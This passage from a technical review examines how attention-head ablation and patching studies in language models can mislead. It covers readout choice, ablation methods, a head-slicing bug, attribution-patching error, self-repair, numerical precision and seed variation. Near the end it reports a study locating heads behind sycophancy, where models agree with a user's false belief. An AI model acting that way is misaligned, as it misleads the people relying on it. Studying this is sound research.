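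Their accuracy figures also illustrate floor effects. Starting accuracy ranged from 25.0% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B to 87.5% in the 72B version. The 3B model cannot lose more than 25 points, however much it depends on the heads removed, so a plot of points lost against size would show a rise even if the heads mattered equally in both models. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 heads in causal order brought accuracy to zero on questions with four options. A model that had lost only the ability to recognise the pattern could still guess and be right about a quarter of the time, so removing the heads must also have damaged something else, such as the ability to answer in the expected form.

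Patching heads one at a time takes a lot of compute in large models, so Pinier and colleagues used attribution patching, a faster estimate, and checked it against full activation patching in Llama 3.1 70B. The effect sizes agreed closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.983, and 19 of the top 20 heads were the same, but the correlation between the full rankings was only 0.60. A few large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while most of the 5,120 heads have small effects that the estimate partly misorders. Attribution patching is therefore accurate enough to find the strongest heads in this model, but not to count how many heads pass a low cut-off. It may not be as accurate in the other 16 models, which would need a similar check.

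### Which readouts to report together

A comparison across sizes should report each model's average logit difference before and after the intervention, along with accuracy over the full vocabulary. Readers can use the raw values to calculate a normalised effect and check whether it looks large only because the baseline is tiny. If the answer has obvious competitors, as in OLMoE, the separate logits of the correct and wrong answers are worth adding. KL divergence is a useful third measure because it captures changes to tokens that logit difference and accuracy miss. Attention and direct contribution can help to choose heads and describe what they do, but a claim that a head matters needs evidence from an intervention.

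*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide, treats agreement between several metrics as stronger evidence than any one of them, and recommends relying most on logit difference when they disagree. The value of agreement depends on which metrics agree. For the large model in the worked example, probability, log-probability, accuracy and KL divergence all make the head look negligible. With two possible answers, all four are calculated from the same two logit differences and flatten when the logit difference is large, so their agreement shows only that the model was confident. Small effects on both accuracy and logit difference are better evidence that a head does little, because logit difference has no ceiling.

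Changing the intervention does not help if the readout stays the same. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) ranked the 1,024 heads of two versions of a model, one dense and one 75% sparse, on nine tasks. The overlap between their top-ten lists, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list and averaged over the tasks, was 0.00585 with both mean ablation and activation patching. This equals one shared head on one of the nine tasks, and chance alone would give about 0.9 shared heads in total. Both methods ranked heads by how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. If either version gave the correct answer a probability close to 1 on these tasks, both methods would have ranked heads by differences too small to mean much, which would explain why they agreed.

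## Choosing the intervention and checking what it removes

Two researchers can use the same readout on the same model and still rank its heads differently if they remove heads in different ways. Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement determines what the experiment measures.

### What to put in a head's place

| Method | Replacement for the head's output | Question |
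|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the model need anything this head writes, even if it writes the same thing on every prompt? |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a set of prompts | Does the model need the part of the output that varies between prompts? |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another prompt | Does the answer depend on what this head does differently on the two prompts? |
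| Activation patching that restores | The head's original output, copied into a run on an altered prompt | How much of the original answer can this head bring back? |

Resample ablation is itself a kind of activation patching, and many papers use the two names interchangeably.

A small invented case shows how the methods can reorder heads. The answer is "Mary" on half of a set of prompts and "John" on the other half. Head P adds 2.0 to the logits of both names on every prompt, and head Q adds 1.5 to the logit of whichever name is correct. If later layers do not react, removing each head on a "Mary" prompt has these effects:

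| Method | Fall in Mary's logit, P | Fall in Mary's logit, Q | Fall in logit difference, P | Fall in logit difference, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Resample from a "John" prompt | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |

If the readout is Mary's logit, P ranks first under zero ablation and Q ranks first under the other two methods. The logit difference avoids this reversal because P affects both names' logits equally. But resample ablation doubles Q's effect on the logit difference, because it replaces a push towards "Mary" with one towards "John" instead of only removing the push. If one study used zero ablation on a small model and another used resample ablation on a large one, the same head would appear twice as strong in the large model.

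Zero ablation can also mislead because a head output of exactly zero never occurs during training, so later layers may respond in ways that have little to do with what the head normally does. In an informal test on Gemma 2 2B, the readout was the activity of one learned feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 cut this activity by 57%. Replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%, and no other head in the layer moved it by more than about 14%. Zeroing alone would therefore have suggested that head 3 drives the feature, which mean replacement does not support. Ablating head 6 reduced a second feature's activity by about 30% under both methods, so some findings hold whichever method is used. The test covers one layer of one model, and its effect sizes come from a single run.

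### The name-task circuit under other methods

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much the method matters for the GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the name task. The usual test keeps the circuit, ablates everything else, and reports the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. The original figure of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads, with the circuit's heads kept only at the token positions where the circuit uses them.

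Miller and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores. With specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections.
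- Ignoring token positions lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave values below zero.
- Using more prompts to calculate the mean output raised the scores.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores than dividing one average by the other. On a few prompts the percentage ran into the tens of thousands.

The version with connections and specific positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, so its score of over 100% is more troubling than the other scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves unlike the model.

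Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers compiled from a known program, which provide a known answer to check against. One of these outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Its only working attention head uses each token's position, which it reads directly from the input. These positions are the same on every prompt, so resample ablation leaves them intact and zero ablation destroys them. The connection that carries them therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. In earlier work, three automated search methods had failed to recover the "true" circuit. Two of them ablated whole components, and the reference circuit assumed zero ablation while the searches used resampling. When Miller and colleagues made all three methods search over connections and used a reference circuit based on resampling, each method recovered it perfectly.

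They conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. On the name task, zero ablation includes the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, while mean ablation holds that prediction fixed and isolates the choice between the two names. Both methods are valid, but a comparison across model sizes needs to use the same one in both models. For mean ablation, this includes calculating the mean from the same templates and the same number of prompts.

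### Why a slice after the output projection is not a head

Code can also remove something other than what its label says. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small. It zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, which is a natural thing to write and does not remove a head. The error arises as follows:

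1. In the joined vector of 768 numbers, head 0 has the first 64 places, head 1 the next 64, and so on.
2. The output projection multiplies this vector by a 768 × 768 matrix. Every number that comes out is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers that went in, so all 12 heads can contribute to it.
3. The layer returns the product, which also has 768 numbers. Its first 64 places are dimensions of the residual stream, and they have no special connection to head 0.
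4. Zeroing those places deletes what all 12 heads wrote to 64 dimensions. It leaves untouched what head 0 wrote to the other 704.

In a layer with two heads and a residual stream of two numbers, if head 0 writes (1, 3) and head 1 writes (2, 1), the layer returns their sum, (3, 4). Removing head 0 should leave (2, 1). Zeroing the first number of that sum instead leaves (0, 4), which keeps most of head 0's output and loses most of head 1's.

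This mistake causes no error in GPT-2, because the joined vector and the layer's output have the same length. In other models the same mistake could produce a false effect of size. Qwen3 0.6B has 16 heads of 128 dimensions in each layer, so its joined vector has 2,048 dimensions, but its residual stream has only 1,024. The slices for heads 8 to 15 would start past the end of the layer's output. PyTorch, the library that most of this research uses, raises no error for an empty slice and changes nothing, so half the heads would score exactly zero. Qwen3 1.7B has the same number of heads and a width of 2,048, so every slice exists. A researcher with this bug could report that the larger model uses twice as many heads.

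Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a copying task, in which the model is given four common words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. Each head's score was the fall in the log-probability of the right word. Across the 144 heads, the scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and no head appeared in both top-five lists. The two scores for a head differed by an average of 0.067 nats (natural-log units), more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head.

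The rest of the audit used only the correct version. Huang split 200 prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured those heads on the other. Huang used two kinds of control, each with 1,000 draws of five heads. One drew from the whole model, and the other matched the layers of the selected heads but excluded those heads. To test whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted their effect on simple additions. Huang then repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with half as many layers.

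| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between faulty and correct scores | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Heads shared by the two top-five lists | 0 | 0 |
| Copying accuracy before ablation | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Mean effect of selected heads, held-out half (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Mean effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Mean effect of layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
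| *p*-value for this difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

An effect of 0.412 nats lowers the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind matched it, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974). So the selected heads matter for the copying task in GPT-2 small.

The evidence that these heads matter for copying in particular is much weaker. Zero-ablating them also raises the loss on addition by 0.273 nats (0.412 − 0.139), about two-thirds of the increase on copying. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference between the two tasks fell to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274). Three of the five heads are in the first layer, which is too early for an induction head. They probably supply something that many tasks use. Mean ablation might have separated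 this general contribution from copying, but Huang ran only zero ablation and lists this as a limitation.

The faulty slice behaved the same way in DistilGPT2, and so did the controls. The specificity test gave a different result, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that the smaller model has more specialised heads. There is only one control task, both models get every addition wrong, and five heads are 7% of the heads in DistilGPT2 but 3.5% of those in GPT-2 small. Huang also warns against treating the heads selected in the two models as counterparts.

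The right place to intervene is each head's own output, just before the output projection. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches heads at this point, which also keeps query heads separate when they share keys and values. The experiment copies activity from a matched prompt and, as a control that is useful for any patching study, from a prompt that follows the same rule with entirely different words. Any improvement from the second prompt must come from information that does not depend on the particular words. Patching from the matched prompt has to produce a larger improvement than this control, and a larger one than patching an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit.

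### Fast estimates and their errors

Exact patching takes a separate run for every head on every prompt, which means 384 runs per prompt in Pythia 410M and 5,120 in Llama 3.1 70B. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from a single gradient calculation. Let $a$ be a head's output in the run under study, $a+\delta$ its output in the other run, and $M$ the readout. The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

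$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

The estimate assumes that the readout changes along a straight line as the head's output moves from $a$ to $a+\delta$. In reality the line bends, and the error is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$.

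*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. For feed-forward neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse. The paper's correction calculates the term with $H$ directly, which requires one more backward pass through the model, and can divide a large patch into several smaller steps.

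They also propose a warning sign, the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names. The head's true effect on the name task is 0.765, the seventh largest in the model, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's $\tilde R$ is 1.32, far above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang suggest distrusting an estimate.

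Heads that detect repeated tokens are also the ones Tigges and colleagues found missing from Pythia 160M. Their result may well be right, because they averaged gradients over several points, which reduces this kind of error, and worked out that circuit by hand. Plain attribution patching alone would not reliably support the same claim.

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the model's range of true scores. The correction in the third column uses five steps.

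| Model | Name task | Name task, corrected | Greater-than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 3.0% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia 410M | 22.3% | 18.0% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8% | 2.9% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 6.6% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 3.5% | 19.5% | 53.2% |

(The greater-than figure for Gemma 2 2B is doubtful, because a note to the same results explains that Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task requires.)

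Before correction, the error on the name task is similar in Pythia 410M (22.3%) and GPT-2 small (18.1%), although the paper treats the first as a high-error case and the second as a low-error case. The models differ much more after a one-step correction, which lowers the error to 12.0% in GPT-2 small but raises it to 47.5% in Pythia 410M, where the patch is too large for the approximation to hold.

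Attribution patching also finds the right heads less reliably in Pythia 410M than in GPT-2 small. Its top ten overlaps with the true top ten by 69.8% in Pythia 410M and by 93.2% in GPT-2 small. If ten heads mattered in each model and had matching roles, attribution patching would find about seven of them in Pythia 410M and nine in GPT-2 small. A researcher who compared the lists would wrongly conclude that the larger model lacks some of the roles or fills them with other heads. Exact patching of every head in both models would remove this false difference.

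The size of this gap is uncertain because a separate ranking test in the same paper, on 50 prompts, gives an overlap of 80% for GPT-2 small. Attribution patching is also not always less accurate in Pythia 410M, since its error on the greater-than task is larger in GPT-2 small. On the name task the error shows no trend with model size, and on factual recall it is large in every model tested. Researchers therefore have to check the estimate for each combination of model and task.

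The warning sign helps, but it does not replace exact patching. In Pythia 410M, the threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) is more cautious. It uses attribution patching only to rank heads and supports every claim with exact patching, partly because the estimated effects of single heads added up to more than the whole gap they were supposed to explain. A comparison across sizes should also patch a random sample of low-ranked heads in each model to check whether the ranking missed any important ones.

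### Heads with a backup

Even exact ablation of the right head can understate its role, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover" heads that copy the correct name mainly when the usual name movers are missing.

In the next invented example, two models have the same main head and the same second head, and in each model all other components together add 1.0 to the logit difference. The models differ only in that model A's second head changes its output when the main head is removed.

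| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Main head adds, normal run | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second head adds, normal run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second head adds, main head removed | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in logit difference without the main head | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fall without the second head | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall without both | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Ablating one head at a time makes the main head look three times as important in model B as in model A. With a cut-off of 2.0, model B has one head for the task and model A has none, so model A seems to spread the task over many weak heads. But removing both heads together has the same effect, 3.5, in each model. The single effects in model A add up to only 1.5, and this shortfall indicates a backup. Only model A can compensate for losing its main head, but both models do the same thing in a normal run.

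Huang's audit would not detect such a pair, because it averages the effects of heads removed one at a time. Testing every pair is feasible only in small models. Pythia 410M has 73,536 pairs of heads, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 13 million. A method that takes less compute is to remove the strongest head, remeasure the direct contributions of all later heads, also remove those whose contributions have grown, and repeat. Each group of removed heads needs its own layer-matched random controls.

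Another approach prevents the repair. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads in Qwen3 1.7B that retrieve information from long texts, so that they could replace the others with a kind of attention that needs less compute. They replace a head's output with its output on a prompt that has a different answer, and hold the outputs of later attention layers at their original values so that later heads cannot compensate. The score is the fall in logit difference, averaged over the answer's tokens, as a share of the gap between the two prompts. In the invented example, freezing the second head's output would give the main head the same score in both models.

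With freezing, a head that works only by passing information to later heads scores close to zero. Tan and colleagues address this by tracing back from the high-scoring heads to the earlier heads that feed them, and they report that about two rounds of tracing are enough for retrieval. When comparing model sizes, it is best to report both the frozen and the ordinary score. The frozen score describes what a head does in a normal run, and the gap between the two scores measures the repair.

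Some repair comes from the final normalisation step rather than from backup heads. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so if removing a head makes the stream 10% smaller, the step scales up everything that remains by 11%. The effect depends on how large the head's output is relative to the stream, which can differ between models, so researchers have to measure repair separately in each one.

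### Numerical precision

Large models usually run in a 16-bit number format, most often bf16, to save memory, while small ones fit easily in 32 bits. The two models can therefore differ in format as well as size. Bf16 stores only 7 bits of a number's fraction, and the gap between neighbouring values grows with their magnitude. The gap is $2^{k-7}$ for values from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}$, so it is 0.125 for logits between 16 and 32, and 8 for logits between 1,024 and 2,048.

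Rounding can give different heads the same score. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 1,043, which bf16 rounds to 1,040. Removing one head lowers the true value to 1,041, and removing another lowers it to 1,038. Both values also round to 1,040, so the heads score zero despite having effects of 2 and 5. A third head lowers the logit by 8, to 1,035, which rounds to 1,032, so it scores 8. At ordinary logit values the gaps between bf16 values are much smaller, but so are the effects of most heads, so many weak heads can still tie.

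Logits this large do occur in Pythia 70M. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the model's loss rises from 4.55 to 6.68 nats in bf16, mostly because the logits are calculated too coarsely to rank the tokens. Storing the weights in bf16 but calculating in 32 bits gave a loss of 4.56, so the damage comes from the calculation, not the stored weights. Pythia 70M is the smallest model in many studies of size, so running the whole family in bf16 would mean comparing the larger models with one degraded by the number format.

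Numerical precision also affects what a head can write to the residual stream. As *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains, adding two bf16 numbers of different size discards the low bits of the smaller one. If an entry of the residual stream is 300, where adjacent bf16 values are 2 apart, a head that adds 0.9 leaves it at 300. Ablating the head would then not change that entry, but it would in 32 bits.

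The attention implementation can also affect the results. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares the textbook implementation, which rounds the attention matrix before using it, with fused versions that keep intermediate values in 32 bits. They agree in 32-bit arithmetic, but in bf16 the largest change in any logit averaged 2.08, and the model's top token changed on 8.0% of prompts. Researchers often switch to the textbook version because it lets them read the attention weights. If they switch only for the ablated run and not for the baseline, part of the measured effect of ablating the head will come from the switch.

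For models too large to run entirely in 32 bits, *PAHQ* (2025) runs automated circuit searches with the weights of the head under test in 32 bits and the rest in 8. The head's effect still passes through later layers with rounded weights, so the scores of a few heads should be checked in full precision.

### Checks on the code

Huang's program runs automatic tests of the ablation before any experiment. The first two checks below come from those tests, and the others follow from the errors described above.

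1. Zero one head and inspect the input to the output projection. Only that head's slice should change.
2. Remove the intervention and run the model again. The original logits should return exactly.
3. Replace a head's output with an identical copy of itself. The logits should not change.
4. Calculate the head's result times its own block of the output projection. Zeroing the head should change the layer's output by this amount, apart from rounding.
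5. Look for heads whose effect is exactly zero on every prompt. They suggest an empty slice or rounding.
6. Repeat the ablation for the top heads and a random sample of others in 32 bits, with the same attention code for the baseline and the ablated run, and compare the order.
7. If the scores come from attribution patching, patch the same heads exactly in both models and report the error for each.

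## Measuring how far two models of the same size differ

Even with the same readout, the same intervention and correct code, two models of the same design can give different results, because each training run starts from different random weights (the seed). Comparing a small model with a large one therefore mixes the effects of size and seed.

Let $Y$ be the quantity measured in each model, such as the effect of removing certain heads. Then

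$$Y_{\text{large}} - Y_{\text{small}} = (\mu_{\text{large}} - \mu_{\text{small}}) + (e_{\text{large}} - e_{\text{small}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over many training runs of one size and $e$ is how far a particular run falls from that average. The effect of size is the difference between the averages. If $e$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ at both sizes, two single models will typically differ by about $1.4\sigma$ even when size has no effect. Estimating $\sigma$ takes at least two runs of the same size, and most studies have only one. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training itself, notes that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it exists in another seed.

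### One small model trained six times

Xu trained the 51-million-parameter code-word retrieval model six times, using a different seed each time. The model has 8 layers of 16 heads. All six runs learned the task. In each run, Xu looked for heads whose output began to vary along many directions as the model learned, a sign that the head had started to carry information about the code word.

| Seed | Heads selected | Layers, counting from 0 |
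|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 0 |
| 271 | 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 149 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 256 | 5 | 5, 6 and 7 |
| 123 | 6 | 5, 6 and 7 |
| 314 | 5 | 5 and 7 |

The number of heads hardly changes between the two seeds, but their position does. If seed 42 had been the only small model in a study and seed 271 the only large one, readers would naturally have concluded that retrieval moves from the first layer to the last two as models grow. The difference in position is real for seed 42 at least, since removing all 32 heads in its last two layers lowered its accuracy late in training only from 0.995 to 0.94.

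The six runs may not use entirely different heads. According to a figure caption in the paper, removing the heads selected in one seed has no effect in the others, but Xu reports an exception in the text. In seed 271, removing the four first-layer heads selected in seed 42 cut accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251, about as much as removing seed 271's own four heads (0.273). Xu concludes that the two runs share those four heads.

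That would be a remarkable coincidence, since head numbers are arbitrary and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from a layer of 16. It seems more likely that removing almost any four first-layer heads damages seed 271. The random control for this test used heads from layers 6 and 7, so it cannot rule this out. Xu's selection method may also have missed some first-layer heads in that run. The selected heads scored only 9 to 11, and Xu says only that no first-layer head scored above 11.

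### How Bali and colleagues match heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did a larger study, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, that doesn't depend on choosing a task. They trained 1,210 GPT-like models in 26 designs. Twenty-four of the designs combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward blocks, and with one of two training algorithms. They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two designs have the shape of GPT-2 small, one for each algorithm, and they trained each 5 times on 9 billion tokens.

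To match heads across runs, they compare attention patterns:

1. Choose one run as the anchor and pick a head in it. Give the anchor and a second run the same prompt.
2. Write out the head's attention pattern as one long vector, and do the same for every head in the same layer of the second run. Calculate the cosine similarity between the anchor head's vector and each of the others.
3. Average each similarity over 100 prompts, and keep the highest average. This is the anchor head's best match in the second run.
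4. Repeat with every other run and average the best matches.

For head $i$ of the anchor, with $N$ runs and a set $P$ of prompts, the score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\,\max_j\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A_i(p),\,A^{(n)}_j(p)\big),$$

where $A_i(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt $p$ and $A^{(n)}_j(p)$ is that of head $j$ in run $n$. Attention weights are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

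In the design with 8 layers of 8 heads and feed-forward blocks, the average score is about 1.0 in the first layer and falls to about 0.70 in the fifth. The other deep designs show a similar dip. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer is 40% to 80% of the way through the model. When Bali and colleagues let a head match a head in any layer of the other run, most best matches still came from nearby layers, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

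Several heads in the anchor can match the same head in the other run, so a score near 1 does not mean that every head has its own counterpart. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble their neighbours within one model, which makes a good match easy to find. Middle-layer heads are the most distinctive, so part of the dip in their scores may come from their variety. The dip still matters for circuit studies, because the heads that researchers name in them are usually distinctive.

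### What changes the match between runs

The gap between the most and least stable layers widens in deeper models, most clearly at 8 and 12 layers. Larger models trained from different seeds may therefore differ more from each other, so an estimate from small models could be too low for large ones. The 12-layer models also differ from the rest in width, training data and number of runs, so comparing the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models gives better evidence about the effect of depth.

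**Prompt length.** Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words and found that the score drops sharply as prompts get longer. Part of the drop occurs because the first token can attend only to itself, which gives every head the same first row in its attention pattern. If one head always attends to the current token and another attends to the previous token whenever there is one, they agree only on that first row. Their cosine similarity is then 1 divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the prompts have similar lengths.

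**Weight decay.** Adam ran without weight decay, while AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly raised the scores in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward blocks, but only a little in shallow models with feed-forward blocks. It hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause the instability. In all 18 designs with more than two layers, layers with larger query weights tended to have lower scores, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

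They also report that the residual stream is much more stable across runs than the heads. But they measured the heads with cosine similarity and the residual stream with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. Because the two scales differ, a higher score for the residual stream is weak evidence that it is more stable.

### Eight heads against sixteen

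The gap between the most and least stable layers is modestly larger in models with 8 heads per layer than in comparable models with 16. This difference does not by itself show that models with more heads are more reproducible.

The scoring rule could produce this result without any such effect. Each head's score is its best match, and the best of 16 candidates tends to be better than the best of 8. If the similarities were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.15, the best of 8 would average 0.71 and the best of 16 would average 0.76. The most stable layers already score close to 1 and have little room to rise, so a larger pool mainly raises the scores of the middle layers, which narrows the gap. Bali and colleagues acknowledge the effect of a larger pool when they let heads match across layers, but not when they compare models with 8 and 16 heads.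 Repeatedly drawing 8 of the 16 candidates at random and averaging the best matches would remove the advantage of the larger pool.

The two groups also differ in their number of attention parameters. The published configuration sets the head dimension at 64 and the width at 512 for any number of heads. The joined output of 8 heads therefore has 512 numbers, the same as the width, while that of 16 heads has 1,024 and requires twice as many attention parameters. As a result, neither this comparison nor the one between released models isolates the effect of dividing a fixed width into more heads.

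### Previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia

Separating the effects of size and seed requires several runs at each of several sizes. The Pythia family has nine seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), and Trott used them to test the proposed axes of correspondence on previous-token heads. At 16 points in training, he measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token in a collection of English stories, then tracked the highest value among each model's heads.

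In every size, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs of all four sizes explained 95% of the variance. The position of the heads varied much more than the timing. In Pythia 14M, the strongest previous-token heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. When Trott used a different measure of attention to the previous token, the results on position changed but the results on timing did not.

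In larger models, the attention pattern developed slightly earlier, grew faster, and reached a higher peak. Because each size had nine runs, Trott could test these trends against the spread between seeds, and all three were statistically significant.

The peak may be higher in larger models partly because they have more heads. It is the maximum over all the heads in a model, and Pythia 410M has eight times as many heads as Pythia 70M. The fitted peak rises by only about 0.10 from 14M to 410M (if the logarithm of size in the fit is to base 10, as in Trott's later analysis). Comparing the top 2% of heads in each model, or the maximum among equal numbers of randomly drawn heads, would show how much of the rise remains after accounting for the number of heads.

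Trott also correlated the training curves of pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the difference between the two averages is more informative than either average. The study measured only attention and did not test whether predictions depend on these heads.

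Other kinds of heads may be less consistent across seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used the same nine seeds of Pythia 14M to study heads that help determine the meaning of ambiguous words. *Position* cites work by Rivière and Trott in which the heads most responsible for this ability were in different layers in different seeds.

### The same design with other training data

Models of the same size can differ for reasons other than their seeds. The model that *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* calls GPT-2 124M has the same number of parameters as the GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues studied, but it did far worse on the name task. It ranked the correct name first on 13% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small.

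The tested model is probably a retrained copy. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses the same label for a model with the shape of GPT-2 small that was trained on FineWeb-10B, a collection of web text, using the public training program nanoGPT. *Pattern Selectivity* doesn't state where its GPT-2 came from, but the two papers are in the same series and share code.

Tokenization is another possible cause. Xu chose names and other words that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but did not check them against GPT-2's tokenizer. If that tokenizer splits some of the names in two, the test would underestimate the model on those prompts. Running the original GPT-2 small on the same 500 prompts would settle the question.

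If the retrained copy is the explanation, two models with the same architecture and number of parameters differ in whether they can do the task. The difference could come from their training data, length of training or seed. It would then be wrong to conclude from one training run that the GPT-2 design cannot do this task at 124 million parameters.

A change of data late in training seems to matter much less. Xu continued training the 124M model on OpenWebText, a collection of English web text, after 17,600 steps on FineWeb, another such collection. The same five heads passed the induction test before and after. The second phase lasted only about half a billion tokens and the two collections are similar, so this does not show what a switch to code or to a language other than English would do.

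### Random heads as a control

Comparing models trained from different random seeds shows how far two models differ by chance. Within one model, a researcher also has to show that the listed heads matter more than other heads. The usual test is a matched-random control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen, unlisted heads from each layer. If removing the random heads does as much damage, the effect depends on the layers rather than on the particular heads listed.

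The number of possible control groups depends on the architecture. Pythia 1B has 8 heads per layer, and Xu lists three induction heads in it, one in layer 4 and two in layer 7, which leaves 105 possible control groups. OLMo 1B has 16 heads per layer, and its three listed heads are each in a different layer, which leaves 3,375. A listed group that takes up most of a layer leaves few possible control groups.

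Several draws are necessary because random groups differ so much, as in Pythia 1B's induction layers. *Pattern Selectivity* reports the ratio of the listed heads' effect to the average effect of its ten random groups. This ratio is unreliable when the average is close to zero. On the name task, it is 34 for the name-mover heads in OLMoE and 7.4 for the S-inhibition heads in Pythia 1B. The order reverses when the effects are measured in standard deviations of the random groups, because they lie 3.4 and 3.9 from the random average, respectively. The name-mover heads in OLMo 1B are only 0.8 standard deviations from the average, which is no evidence that they matter more than their neighbours.

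Using only ten draws also limits how strong the control's evidence can be. Even if the listed heads do more damage than all ten groups, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. With 1,000 draws, as in Huang, the equivalent probability would be 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

### Controls matched for the size of the output

Random heads from matching layers may still be a poor comparison if their outputs to the residual stream are much smaller than those of the listed heads, because removing any large vector could disturb the model, whatever information it carries.

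This risk is high in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) because its selection rule favours heads that write large vectors. The paper looks for heads involved in both judging whether a statement is false and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. It ranks heads by how much the vector they write differs between two kinds of prompt, and keeps those near the top for both tasks. Pandey compared these shared heads with random heads whose output projections have the same norm (overall size) in six models, and also with random heads matched only in number in five of those models. The table gives the change in logit difference.

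| Model | Heads | Shared heads | Random, same norm | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
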